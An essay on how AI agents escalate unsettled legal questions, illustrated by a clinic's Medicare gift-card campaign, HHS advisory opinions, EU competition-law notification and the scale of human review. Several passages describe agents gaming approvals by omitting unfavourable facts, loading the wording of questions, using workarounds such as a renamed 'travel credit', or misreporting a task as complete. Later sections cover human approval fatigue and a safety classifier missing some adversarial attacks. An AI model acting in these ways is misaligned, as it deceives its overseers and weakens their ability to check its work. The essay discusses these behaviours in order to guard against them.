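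Competition makes this worse. Hernandez Delgado discusses O'Keefe and colleagues' fear of "AI henchmen", agents that serve their principals even when this breaks the law, and notes that market demand could encourage them. A user comparing two shopping agents will notice if one stops more often, but probably won't know whether it was right to stop.

There is some evidence that firms do not always abuse the power to judge their own case. Companies seem to have dropped many of their weaker arguments for excluding shareholder proposals once SEC staff stopped assessing them. But the companies still had to send their reasons to the shareholder, who could sue. An operator's answer to its own agent normally stays inside the company, so the people it affects cannot challenge it.

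When a yes would benefit the operator but harm someone else, the question should go to someone outside the team that profits. An outside law firm is better than the product manager, although the operator still pays the firm. AULA's records would help an auditor find suspicious approvals. But the operator also writes most of the rules that determine which questions reach a human, so it could protect itself by keeping such questions from reaching one.

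Legal duties could help too. Lawfare reports that participants in the Cambridge workshop overwhelmingly thought AI chatbots met the traditional tests for fiduciary duties, which are duties of loyalty like those a lawyer owes a client. If courts imposed such duties on the companies that provide agents, a company that answered in its own favour at a user's expense could owe damages. These duties would do little for people on the other side of a transaction, such as a tenant whose landlord uses an agent to file an eviction claim. Insurers could require better escalation as a condition of cover, but according to Lawfare, cybersecurity insurance seems to have fallen short of similar hopes.

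Outside oversight may also improve the agent's behaviour. Wiser Human, an AI safety organisation, tested ten models and found that they committed fewer harmful acts when promised a pause and review through an outside escalation channel.

### Could agents ask a public body?

A public body would earn nothing from the warranty feature and so would have less reason to approve it. Agents would send their open questions to their operators, who would combine duplicates, confirm the facts and forward one question for each type of act. The public body would then publish an answer that every agent with matching facts could use, including agents whose operators would rather not have asked.

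An operator can already put a legal question to a public body by requesting a tax ruling or petitioning for a declaratory order, but the process is slow. No public body appears to run a channel designed for AI agents' open legal questions, though a small pilot could easily go unnoticed.

The closest public projects that Blycha and colleagues describe belong to the Rules as Code movement, in which governments publish legal rules as software. New Zealand began a programme in 2018, and the French tax administration has coded parts of its tax law in Catala. In 2020 the Australian state of New South Wales translated its community gaming regulation into code, which its consumer agency used to build a compliance tool. An agent with access to such code could get an official answer in well under a second.

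However, most of this work is still at the pilot stage and covers precise rules, such as who qualifies for a benefit or how to calculate a tax. Australian commentators cited by Blycha and colleagues note that a provision requiring judgment still needs a human decision-maker. Coded rules help with settled questions, which capable agents can increasingly answer on their own. A charity's agent might use them to check whether a raffle complies with the gaming regulation, but Perplexity's Assistant could not have used them to determine whether it was "accessing" Amazon.

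Open questions could go to a randomly drawn panel of judges, which O'Keefe and colleagues suggest for disputes involving law-following agents. American federal judges could not answer hypothetical questions, but agency staff could. A regulator could start by taking only operators' questions about a single statute and about acts that many agents are likely to repeat. It could charge a fee that rose with the number of agents covered, so that small firms would pay less than large ones.

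## Writing the request, waiting, and relying on the answer

Suppose a clinic manager tells the scheduling agent to text 400 overdue patients and offer a $50 Visa gift card to anyone who books a colonoscopy to screen for bowel cancer by the end of March. All 400 are on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. The agent stops because the clinic's lawyer has put payments to patients on the agent's list of acts that always need a human.

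Two federal laws cause the doubt. One imposes civil penalties on anyone who offers a Medicare patient something of value likely to influence the patient's choice of provider. The other, the anti-kickback statute, makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully offer anything of value to bring in business that a federal health programme will pay for. But the civil law has an exception for incentives that promote preventive care, which includes cancer screening, so competent lawyers could defend either answer.

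### Asking the inspector general

The clinic can put the question to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which polices fraud in federal health programmes. Congress set up a process in 1996 for the office to issue advisory opinions on these laws. HHS OIG's *Advisory Opinions FAQs* say that the asker must be a party to the arrangement and either already be running it or genuinely plan to. So the clinic qualifies, but the company that sells the scheduling agent does not, unless it also takes part in the gift-card plan. The office won't answer hypotheticals, general questions of interpretation or questions about "model" arrangements.

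Under US federal regulations (*42 CFR Part 1008*), the clinic can say in its request that it will go ahead only if the answer is favourable. If the clinic is a corporation, its chief executive or a comparable officer must certify that the facts are true and complete, knowing the penalties for false statements. As with an IRS ruling, an agent could write the request but not sign it.

The office has 10 working days to accept the request, decline it or ask for more information. It then has 60 days to answer, but the clock stops while it waits for information, payment or an outside expert. The wait can be much longer. HHS OIG's *Final Notice of Termination of OIG Advisory Opinion No. 21-19* (2026) shows that a drug company waited seven months for an answer after asking on November 2, 2025, for an update to an old opinion.

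The asker pays the office's cost of producing the answer, which is about $5,000 to $8,000 for the simplest requests and $10,000 or more for complex ones. The asker can set an amount at which the office must check with it before spending more. An asker that withdraws its request still pays for the work already done, and the office may keep the papers and use them for any governmental purpose.

An opinion binds HHS and the party that requested it, but not the Department of Justice, which prosecutes crimes under the anti-kickback statute. An unfavourable opinion means the plan looks too risky to protect. It does not forbid the plan or establish that it is illegal, because the office takes no view on anyone's intent. Still, a clinic that went ahead after an unfavourable opinion would struggle to claim later that it had not known of the risk. A clinic that never asks is safer in this respect,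 since nobody may use its failure to ask as evidence that it meant to break the law.

Few people request an opinion. By November 25, 2026, the office had issued only 21 opinions that year, according to HHS OIG's *Browse Advisory Opinions*, and at least 18 of them were favourable. Requesters who expect an unfavourable opinion can withdraw before the office issues it, so the high share of favourable opinions doesn't mean most plans are safe.

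### A gift card that won approval

The office has considered a similar plan. The manufacturer of a colorectal cancer test and its laboratory wanted to give patients a Visa or Mastercard gift card worth up to $75 for returning a stool sample. More than 30% of patients whose doctors had ordered the test never returned the kit. Medicare paid the laboratory about $500 for each test.

In *OIG Advisory Opinion No. 23-03* (2023), HHS OIG considered the two laws separately. Under the civil law, the card qualified for the preventive-care exception because the test was a recommended screening, the offer was not tied to other services, and $75 was not out of proportion to the test's value. The card also could not be turned into cash, although people could spend it almost like cash.

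Under the anti-kickback statute, the office concluded that the card would be an illegal payment if the companies had the necessary intent, but said it would not punish them because the risk of fraud and abuse was minimal. A "favourable" opinion therefore does not necessarily mean that a plan is legal. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims notes that the office typically disfavours gift cards that encourage patients to get care the government pays for.

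The clinic's facts differ from those in this opinion in several ways that mattered to the office, so if the clinic's agent finds the opinion, it can't safely infer that a $50 card is fine because a $75 card was.

| | Opinion 23-03 | The clinic's plan |
|---|---|---|
| What earns the card | Returning a completed kit | Booking an appointment |
| Who gets the offer | Patients with a prescriber's order who had not returned the kit after at least two contacts | Every overdue Medicare patient |
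| Choice of provider | Only one laboratory performs the test | Two other clinics nearby offer colonoscopies |
| Further care | The offer is not tied to any later treatment | The clinic would sell any follow-up treatment itself |
| Limit | One card per patient in 36 months | None |

The type of screening matters too. The office quoted the agency that runs Medicare as saying that a stool test has advantages as a first step, partly because 46% of screening colonoscopies reportedly found no polyps. The clinic would be paying patients to choose colonoscopy, the more invasive procedure. The office also warned that it would likely have reached a different conclusion had any of the facts been different.

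### What the agent should send to a human

The clinic would probably not wait months for an official answer about a campaign that ends in March, so the agent should first send a request to someone at the clinic who can change the plan. The request could look like this.

> **To:** the practice manager, with a copy to the clinic's lawyer
>
> **Planned act:** On Monday, March 8, the agent would text 400 Medicare patients and offer each a $50 Visa gift card for booking a screening colonoscopy by March 31. It has not sent any texts.
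>
> **Question:** Would this offer violate the federal ban on inducements to Medicare patients or the anti-kickback statute?
>
> **Facts:** Of the 400 patients, 70 are over 75 (appointment system, March 3). The clinic would carry out any follow-up treatment (price list). Two other clinics within ten miles offer colonoscopies (their websites, March 3). The purpose is to "win patients back from Lakeside" (manager's message, March 2).
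>
> **Not known:** The agent does not know whether the card works at cash machines or whether each patient's doctor has recommended a colonoscopy.
>
> **Best argument that it is lawful:** The civil law allows incentives for preventive care if they cannot be converted to cash, are not tied to other services and are not disproportionately large. The inspector general accepted a card of up to $75 in Opinion 23-03.
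>
> **Best argument that it is unlawful:** Only the companies that requested that opinion may rely on it. Their card rewarded a completed test that only one laboratory performs. This card rewards booking and could draw patients away from competitors. An offer that meets the preventive-care exception could still violate the anti-kickback statute.
>
> **Stakes:** An unlawful offer could lead to civil penalties and exclusion from Medicare. Anyone who acted knowingly and willfully could face up to ten years in prison. If the clinic drops the offer, about 40 appointments may stay empty (manager's estimate).
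>
> **Deadline:** The agent needs an answer by noon on Friday, March 5. Without one, it will send ordinary reminders that do not mention a card.

The sources let the lawyer check a fact without repeating the agent's research, and the dates show when it may be out of date. The "not known" line matters as much as the facts, because a missing fact can decide the question. If the card can pay out cash, for example, the preventive-care exception fails and the lawyer doesn't need to read further. The agent should look up what it can before asking, but it should not guess at the rest.

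The question names one action and two laws because a vaguer question, such as "Is this compliant?", could get a yes from someone who had considered only patient privacy. The agent also leaves out its own verdict on whether the action is legal, as it would under algorithmic resignation.

If the clinic later decides to ask the inspector general for an opinion, much of the work will already be done. The request needs a complete description of the plan, copies or drafts of the relevant documents, the names of everyone involved and the specific provisions in doubt. It doesn't have to argue the other side. Bass, Berry & Sims describe an optional part of the official template where requesters explain why they should get a favourable opinion. The inspector general's office has its own lawyers to find the opposing argument, but a clinic manager doesn't, so the agent has to supply it to the manager.

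### Missing facts and loaded questions

The least favorable fact in the sample is the manager's remark about winning patients back from Lakeside. It suggests that the card's purpose is to take business from a competitor, which is close to what both laws are meant to stop. An agent that has learned to get approvals would be inclined to leave the remark out.

Leaving it out could make the answer worthless. In the gift-card opinion, the office relied entirely on the facts the companies certified, without investigating them, and stated that the opinion would have no force if they had hidden or misrepresented anything material. eCFR's *§ 1008.45 Rescission, termination or modification* lets the office cancel such an opinion back to the day it was issued, but only if the asker failed to disclose the relevant facts fully and accurately. If the clinic left it out, it could hand out cards for two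 years and then find that the opinion had never protected it.

A lawyer's private advice has the same weakness. A clinic claiming that it followed legal advice in good faith has to show what it told the lawyer.

An agent can also steer the answer through its wording, without leaving anything out. It could ask whether the clinic may thank patients for having a recommended cancer screening, or whether the clinic may pay Medicare patients $50 to choose it over Lakeside. Both questions describe the same texts, but a tired manager might well say yes to the first and no to the second.

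Wording can change people's answers even when the facts are identical. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that threatened 600 lives. When one option was described as meaning that 200 people would certainly be saved, 72% chose it. When the same option was described as meaning that 400 people would certainly die, 22% chose it. The question was hypothetical and the participants were not lawyers, so the effect on a legal team may well be smaller.

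Including the best argument for each side in the request helps, but an agent biased toward finishing the task may write a weak argument against proceeding. The operator can have a separate model write the opposing argument from the same facts. The operator can also occasionally give a second lawyer the raw facts instead of the agent's request and see whether the answer changes.

### While nobody has answered

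The clinic's agent has four options between Wednesday, when it asks, and Friday, when it needs an answer.

The agent can **stop completely**. This is the safest choice legally, but 400 people overdue for a cancer screening will hear nothing in the meantime. That hardly matters for two days, but it could matter a great deal if the clinic asks the inspector general and waits seven months for an answer.

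It can **do the clearly lawful part** by sending reminders without a gift card. This would also improve the clinic's position if it later wanted to offer cards. The laboratory in Opinion 23-03 offered its card only after at least two contacts had failed, and the office gave weight to the possibility that these patients would otherwise never have returned the kit. By sending reminders first, the clinic would learn which patients respond without being paid.

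It can **take a step that it can undo**, such as holding appointment slots, drafting the letter or getting a refundable quote for the cards. Sending the offer with a plan to cancel it if the lawyer objects would not qualify. Both laws cover offering a reward as well as paying one, so any violation would occur when the text was sent.

Or it can **drop the task**. Suppose 100 patients would take the card, but 60 would have booked anyway. If each of the 40 extra appointments brings in $300 after costs, the clinic gains $12,000, or $7,000 after spending $5,000 on cards. Even a simple advisory opinion could cost that much, so for a single campaign the clinic should drop the card or find a safer version. A chain that wants to run the campaign every year has a much better reason to request an opinion.

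An agent under pressure to fill appointments may look for a fifth option, such as calling the card a "travel credit", splitting it into five smaller gifts, or getting a supplier to send it. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own AI models, published in September 2026, requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, but Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the company intends it to guide model development from 2027.

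An unanswered question is not yet a rule, so the operator has to tell the agent to treat it as one. The agent also needs a way to distinguish lawful parts of the task from workarounds. One useful test is whether a step would still be acceptable if the final answer were no. An ordinary reminder passes, but a "travel credit" fails because it gives the patient the same inducement under another name.

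The agent also has to make it clear when it hasn't completed a task. If it sends the reminders and marks the campaign "complete", the manager may assume that patients received the offer. The log should state that the agent sent 400 reminders and no gift-card offers, and that the legal question is still pending.

### Who can rely on a yes

If the clinic is told it can hand out the cards, does so, and later learns that the answer was wrong, its protection depends mostly on who gave the answer.

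In a favourable opinion, the inspector general's office promises not to take action over anything the clinic did in good faith reliance on the opinion, as long as the clinic disclosed all the material facts and ran the plan as described.

Criminal law has a more general defence, set out in section 2.04 of the Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many states have drawn on. The defence covers people who reasonably relied on an official statement of the law that later turned out to be wrong. The statement can come from a statute, a court decision, an administrative order or permission, or an official interpretation by the public officer or body legally responsible for interpreting, administering or enforcing that law. The defendant has to prove that the defence applies.

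The US Constitution also gives some protection of this kind. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), a state commission investigating subversive activities had led witnesses to believe they could refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them. But a state immunity law had removed that right, and Ohio convicted them of contempt for not answering. The Supreme Court called this "an indefensible sort of entrapment by the State". The inspector general's opinion does not bind the Justice Department, but if the department prosecuted the clinic despite a favourable opinion, the clinic could make a similar argument, and probably a good one.

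People who rely on their own reading of the law are much less safe. Julio Marrero, a federal prison guard, carried a pistol without a licence in New York because he thought a state exemption for "peace officers" covered him. The wording was unclear enough that a trial judge agreed with him and dismissed the charge. An appeals court reinstated it, and in *People v. Marrero* (1987) New York's highest court upheld his conviction by four votes to three. An agent that acts on its own prediction of how a court will rule exposes its operator to much the same risk, however good its reasoning.

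Official advice is also a weak basis for claiming public money. Charles Richmond, a retired Navy welder with a disability pension, asked a Navy employee relations specialist how much he could earn without losing it. The specialist gave him the old limit and an outdated form. Richmond worked overtime as a school bus driver, earned too much under the new rule, and lost six months of payments, worth $3,993. In *OPM v. Richmond* (1990) the Supreme Court ruled against him, because the Constitution allows payments from the Treasury only if Congress has authorised them, and an official's mistake cannot change that. The court left open whether bad advice could ever bind the government in other kinds of case.

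A Medicare provider had the same experience in *Heckler v. Community Health Services* (1984). The home-care provider had asked the insurance company that handled its Medicare claims how to treat certain grants. The company repeatedly gave it the wrong answer, and the government later demanded about $71,000 back. The Supreme Court sided with the government, noting that the advice was only oral and that putting advice in writing makes its author think harder and lets others check it. If the clinic's agent phones a Medicare helpline and is told that gift cards are fine, the clinic should not count on keeping the money it earns from them.

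The clinic manager's approval gives even less protection, because the manager is not a public officer charged by law with interpreting the anti-kickback statute. If the manager approves the offer after reading the agent's request, the request may help a prosecutor show that the clinic knew about the problem. Advice from the clinic's lawyer is more useful. The statute punishes only people who act knowingly and willfully, and honest reliance on a lawyer who knew all the facts can be evidence that the clinic did not act that way.

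The manager's approval still matters inside the clinic because it shows who accepted the risk, but the agent should not record it as legal clearance. The defences also depend on what a person believed and why. If an agent finds an official statement and acts on it without telling anyone, the clinic may be unable to show that any person relied on it. The agent should therefore pass the statement to someone at the clinic before acting.

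### Using an answer again

The laboratory in Opinion 23-03 can send thousands of gift cards without asking again, and it shouldn't matter whether people or copies of an agent send the letters, as long as what happens in practice matches the facts the laboratory certified.

A competitor with an identical plan gets no protection from the opinion, and may not use it as evidence that it obeyed the law. In January 2026 the inspector general approved a test manufacturer's plan to waive certain commercially insured patients' share of the cost of a colorectal screening test. In November it approved a very similar plan from a laboratory. The first opinion was already public, but if the laboratory was a different company, it needed its own opinion. A chain of clinics should therefore name in its request every clinic that will use the answer, much as the manufacturer and its laboratory applied together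 in 2023.

As with tax rulings, lawyers still read published opinions for guidance. The law firm AGG's *HHS OIG Advisory Opinion 26-01* compares the January plan with the 2023 gift card. An agent can make similar comparisons in the arguments section of its request, but it should not treat someone else's opinion as permission.

An opinion can also stop covering the company that asked for it. The drug company that waited seven months had obtained an opinion in 2021 allowing it to give patients free eye drops for the side effects of one of its products. It later changed both the product and the programme. In June 2026 the office terminated the old opinion and issued a new one for the current programme. Formal terminations are rare. The office has issued several hundred opinions. It had terminated only five before this one, according to Paul Hastings' *OIG Gives Green Light to Free Eye Drops*.

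A much more common danger is probably that an opinion lapses without anyone noticing. The office warns that an opinion may lose its force if the relevant facts or laws change and the asker doesn't seek a modification. It doesn't monitor for these changes, so the company has to notice them itself. An agent might make such a change without realising that it matters, for instance by raising the value of a card from $75 to $80 because more patients respond.

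The clinic should therefore store an answer with the facts it depends on. Suppose its lawyer advises against the original offer but thinks a narrower one is defensible, and the manager accepts the remaining risk. The record could look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Answer | The clinic may offer a $50 card for completing a screening colonoscopy, but not for booking one |
| Source | The manager's decision of March 19, on the lawyer's written advice |
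| Legal effect | Private advice; it binds no regulator or court |
| Who may use it | This clinic only |
| Check before each letter | The patient is 75 or younger, has a doctor's recommendation, has not responded to two reminders and has had no earlier card; the card cannot produce cash |
| Ends | After 12 months, or at once if the clinic changes the card or the offer, or the law changes |
| Who watches for changes | The lawyer |

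Before each letter, ordinary software can check the conditions in the record, much as AULA's interlock checks an agent's acts. If the system lacks a fact, such as whether a doctor recommended the procedure, the condition fails and the agent asks again. The fixed end date limits how long the agent can rely on an answer after a change that nobody notices. Twelve months is a guess, and a clinic in a fast-changing area of law should choose a shorter period.

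Every copy of the agent should consult the same record each time it acts. If the inspector general ends an opinion, the requester stays protected for past acts only by stopping promptly, in good faith and within the time the office sets. A copy that saved last month's favorable opinion in its own memory could keep sending cards after the clinic has promised to stop.

Refusals need an end date too. HHS OIG's *Browse Advisory Opinions* lists an unfavourable opinion from September 2024 on an insurer's proposal to share savings with groups it covered through a type of employer health plan. In April 2026 the inspector general issued a favourable opinion on a proposal to share savings with such groups "in certain circumstances". An agent that had stored the first opinion as "sharing savings is not allowed" would have rejected the second proposal without asking anyone.

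## Keeping human answers sound when agents ask in large numbers

The clinic's lawyer had one question to answer. An operator whose agents carry out a million tasks a day will get 1,000 questions a day if the agents escalate just 0.1% of those tasks. At 20 minutes each, answering them takes 333 hours, or about 42 people working eight-hour days.

### What changes the number of reviewers

To find the number of reviewers needed, multiply the daily tasks by the escalation rate and the minutes per question, then divide by 480, the minutes in an eight-hour day.

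| Change to the example | Questions a day | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 42 |
| Agents escalate 1% of tasks | 10,000 | 417 |
| Agents escalate 0.01% of tasks | 100 | 4 |
| Each question takes an hour | 1,000 | 125 |
| Each question takes two minutes | 1,000 | 4 |
| Agents work seven days a week and reviewers work five | 1,000 | 58 |

The escalation rate is the hardest of these numbers to predict. It can jump when the operator switches models, and even a sensible rule can raise it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that about 0.8% of the actions agents took through the company's public interface appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. If an operator's agents took a million actions a day and asked about every irreversible one, they would send 8,000 questions a day and need 333 reviewers. A fixed list therefore has to name particular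 irreversible acts.

A team of exactly 42 also has no slack. If the escalation rate rises from 0.1% to 0.12%, 1,200 questions arrive each day and the team can answer 1,008. After 30 working days, 5,760 questions are waiting, which is nearly six days' work. The team could keep up by spending 17 minutes on each question instead of 20, and nobody outside it would notice. For four decades, the European Commission, the EU's executive, faced the same choice between delay and less care.

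### 37,450 cases in four years

European competition law bans agreements between firms that restrict competition, but it exempts those whose benefits outweigh the harm. From 1962 only the Commission could grant an exemption, and firms usually had to notify it of an agreement to get one. For example, if a toolmaker promised one dealer the exclusive right to sell its drills in Belgium, and this restricted competition, the contract was void until the Commission exempted it.

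Firms had good reasons to notify. An exemption could take effect no earlier than the date of notification, so waiting was risky, and notifying generally brought immunity from fines. American taxpayers, by contrast, often have reason to keep quiet.

In 1961, an advisory committee warned that the paperwork would overwhelm the European Commission. By 1967, 37,450 cases had piled up in four years, according to the Commission's *White Paper on Modernisation of the Rules Implementing Articles 85 and 86* (1999). To decide a case formally, the Commission had to invite comments from outsiders, consult a committee of national representatives, and publish its decision in every official language. It found three ways around this procedure.

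- **It excluded small cases.** A 1970 notice said that the ban did not cover agreements with a negligible effect on trade or competition.
- **It wrote block exemptions.** These regulations exempted whole categories of agreement, such as exclusive distribution, if the contract met listed conditions. A firm whose contract fitted did not need to notify, and applications fell considerably.
- **It sent comfort letters.** From the early 1970s, an official would write that the agreement appeared to be lawful or to qualify for exemption. This avoided most of the formal steps.

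By 1999 the Commission was sending 150 to 200 comfort letters a year and closing more than 90% of notifications informally, with a letter or by filing the case away. Firms generally accepted the letters, but the EU's highest court held in 1980 that they did not bind national courts, so the toolmaker's dealer could still argue in court that the contract was void. Competitors also had little chance to object to a letter, because the Commission rarely published a notice before sending one.

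The Commission got little useful information from all this work. In more than 35 years, it prohibited only nine notified agreements that nobody had complained about. Firms in serious cartels usually did not notify them. Notifications and complaints took up so much time that the Commission started only 13% of its new cases between 1988 and 1998 on its own initiative. Some firms notified an agreement just to stall a case against them in a national court.

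The white paper considered ways to repair the system. Sharing notifications with national authorities would have redistributed the work without reducing it. Approving every agreement that the Commission did not oppose within six months would have given firms a strong reason to notify more agreements. Similarly, if an operator halves the time needed to answer a question, product teams may let their agents ask more often, and the workload may not halve.

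### What replaced notification, and what firms lost

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2002) ended notification from May 1, 2004. According to the preamble, the main reasons were that notification kept the Commission from concentrating on the worst infringements and cost firms a lot. Since then, an agreement that meets the conditions for exemption has been valid from the start, and national courts and authorities can apply those conditions too. Firms assess their own agreements using block exemptions, published guidelines and past cases.

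The Commission did become more active. A staff paper from the European Commission (2009) reports that its open cases fell from 943 in 2000 to 225 in 2007. The Commission fined cartels in 34 decisions in the first five years of the new system, compared with 18 decisions against cartels in all of the 1990s. The reform was only part of the reason, because the Commission had begun to change its priorities before 2004 and had also improved its scheme for rewarding cartel members that confess.

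Steinvorth (2022) explains in *European Commission Changes its Policy on Providing Guidance* that firms lost the chance to get an official exemption confirming that a contract was valid. Some told the Commission that the uncertainty deterred investments they would have considered under the old system. The Commission found no evidence of real problems, and pointed out that the old system had left most agreements in "legal limbo" because so few received a formal decision. That point is fair, but the Commission was judging its own reform, and it is hard to find evidence of investments that were never made.

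The new system worked worst for open questions. The regulation lets the Commission declare, in exceptional cases, that the ban does not apply to an agreement, but by 2022 it had apparently never done so. Under a 2004 notice, firms could also ask for guidance letters on "novel or unresolved questions", but in the first five years very few did, and none of their requests came close to qualifying.

The Commission loosened the conditions in 2022, after issuing a couple of comfort letters during the pandemic. It still considers only questions that existing law leaves unclear and that are worth answering publicly, for example because many firms use the same practice. Applicants must include their own analysis. Letters do not bind courts or national authorities, but the Commission promises not to fine a firm that relied on one in good faith.

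The first two letters under the revised notice came in July 2025. According to CDE Almería's *Commission issues guidance on sustainability deal to cut CO₂ emissions*, one concerned a plan to cut emissions from port equipment. The other concerned a group negotiating licences in the car industry. Freshfields' *European Commission gives informal guidance on port equipment sustainability agreement* calls this the first formal use of a procedure dating from 2004.

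An operator that replaces a crowded queue with general rules could make the same mistake by keeping a channel for new questions but setting conditions so strict that no question gets through. If agents stop sending new questions, the operator should check whether the law has become clear or the agents have given up asking.

### Approving without reading

A reviewer with too many requests can also clear them by approving everything. For a long time, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked users by default to approve each command and file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

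Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. This does not prove they were careless, because most commands are safe. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 3% of requests were bad.

Better evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

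Volume made review worse, but it was not the main problem, because testers approved about five of every six dangerous commands even early in a session. If an operator halved the number of requests, its reviewers might still miss most of the dangerous ones.

The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful, though they didn't know what the test was about.

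Many users avoid the requests. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and almost all of those users had rules broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic's February 2026 study is more encouraging. It found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from checking every step to watching for trouble. This can work for code, where a programmer can often undo a mistake, but it would not work for the clinic's gift cards, because sending the offer could itself be illegal.

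Users also looked harder at larger decisions. When Claude Code presented a whole plan for approval, they rejected it 39% of the time. Some rejections must have been matters of taste, but they show that people were reading. An agent with a legal doubt should therefore ask once about the whole campaign before it starts, rather than 400 times about individual texts.

An agent's own questions can waste a reviewer's time too. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests that it has some sense of when it is unsure. But its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may also stop at the wrong moments. An operator should send questions about preferences and missing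 passwords to the user, so lawyers see only the legal ones.

### When the authority's answer is automated

A public authority that gets more questions than its staff can handle can use software to answer them. The IRS's online Interactive Tax Assistant asks taxpayers about their situation and gives them an answer, and the US immigration service has a chatbot called Emma. These tools can help people who would never pay for a lawyer or a ruling.

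Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky, law professors who have studied such tools, warn of "simplexity", where the tools can make unsettled or complicated law look simple. The simplified version may favour either the government or the user. People with good advisers can find out where it departs from the law, but others may claim too little or take a position that an auditor later rejects.

Suppose the clinic's agent asked an official chatbot whether a clinic may reward patients for preventive care. "Yes, if the reward cannot be turned into cash" would be a reasonable short answer about the civil law, but it would leave out the other conditions and the anti-kickback statute. A person might still wonder whether it was that simple, but an agent that had stopped because the law was unclear could treat the question as settled, and so could every other copy of the agent.

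Users generally cannot hold an agency to what its chatbot tells them. It is less clear whether an honest user who relies on the answer could avoid a penalty. In 2022 the advisory body ACUS recommended that agencies consider this question and tell users what they decide. Until an agency does so, an operator should record a chatbot's answer as general information, not permission. The agent should save the exact question, answer and date, which could help show good faith, but it should still escalate the question.

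### Can one AI answer another's questions?

An operator could also put an AI system between its agents and its lawyers. Claude Code's auto mode, which became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans in August 2026, has a roughly similar design. A separate classifier checks each action, allowing safe ones and blocking those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions manually again.

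The classifier did far better than people on the dangerous commands from the experiment. It blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%, and did not get worse as sessions grew longer. The testers caught only six commands that it missed, so adding human review would have raised the total to just under 90%.

Those commands were clearly dangerous and the experimenters knew the right answer, but nobody knows the right answer to an open legal question. An automated answer just moves that question from the agent to the system that answers it. If an AI system had told every shopping agent in March 2026 that it was not "accessing" Amazon, the agents would have been consistent, but Judge Chesney's order would still have applied to Perplexity.

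Moving the question to a central system may even make it harder to see. When agents decide for themselves, some may hesitate or disagree, and an auditor can find those differences in the logs, whereas a central system gives every agent the same confident answer. Its mistakes are also systematic, so someone who finds an argument it wrongly accepts can use that argument against every agent that relies on it. The AI safety company Apollo Research tested auto mode's classifier against synthetic attacks designed to defeat it. The classifier missed 12% of them, and still missed 7% after Anthropic had improved it.

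An AI system can still do much of the work by rejecting requests that are clearly unlawful, returning those with missing facts, and finding earlier human answers that fit. If it finds none, it should pass the question to a person. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The experiment shows why such reviews must be few and thorough, since a person who approves a dangerous command after 50 routine ones is a poor safeguard.

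### Reducing the number of questions

Operators and authorities have several ways to handle a large volume of questions.

| Remedy | What it improves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping identical questions | Reviewers answer each question once | A false match applies an answer to the wrong facts |
| Publishing answers | Others can avoid asking, and affected people can object | Reviewers may become more cautious, and the operator may reveal its plans |
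| Turning repeated answers into a general rule | Most ordinary cases never reach a reviewer | The rule also covers cases that nobody has examined |
| Charging for questions | Teams send fewer trivial ones | Teams may hide the doubtful ones |
| Spot checks of reviewers | The operator can tell whether reviewers read the requests | Reviewers spend time on tests and second opinions |

General rules probably save the most work, but they are hard to write at the start. The Commission says notification gave it the cases it used to build a coherent body of law. An operator may likewise need to answer many questions individually for a few months before it can tell which facts matter.

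The form of the rule matters too. The Commission's older block exemptions listed the clauses a contract could contain, and firms had to write their contracts to fit. In 1999 it proposed to exempt everything in a category except listed forbidden clauses, as long as the firms' market share stayed below a threshold. An operator could similarly let its agents buy anything under $100 from any shop, unless the shop has objected, the product needs a licence, or the purchase renews automatically. The Commission can withdraw a block exemption from a particular agreement that turns out to be harmful, and an operator should keep a similar power.

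Fees are the least attractive way to limit questions inside a company. The Commission acknowledged that notifying was expensive, especially for medium-sized firms, yet thousands did it for the protection. A product team gets little protection from asking its own lawyers, and may earn more if its agents don't ask. Even a small charge could persuade the team to have them ask less often. If the operator does charge, it should do so only for questions that its published answers already cover.

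Suppose the operator with 1,000 questions a day writes rules that settle 600 of them, and software matches another 300 to earlier answers. Four people could answer the remaining 100 at 20 minutes each, but cutting the team that far would be a mistake. With 13 reviewers, the operator could spend an hour on each new question and still need less than a third of the original 42. Someone should also check a sample of the matches, because if the software wrongly matched 2% of the 300 repeated questions, six agents a day would act on an answer that did not fit their facts.

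The operator must also check whether the 13 reviewers are reading carefully. It can plant five requests a day with a known flaw, such as a missing fact that decides the question. Each reviewer would then see about eight a month, and the tests would take less than one person's time. A reviewer who catches 90% of the flaws would miss about one of the eight, while one who performs like Anthropic's testers would miss about seven.

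Planted requests work only when the right answer is known. For open questions, the operator can give a second lawyer the same request without the first lawyer's answer and compare their reasons. Careful lawyers may well disagree, so different conclusions do not show that either was careless. A reviewer who approves a plan without mentioning the strongest argument against it, even though the agent set it out in the request, is more worrying.
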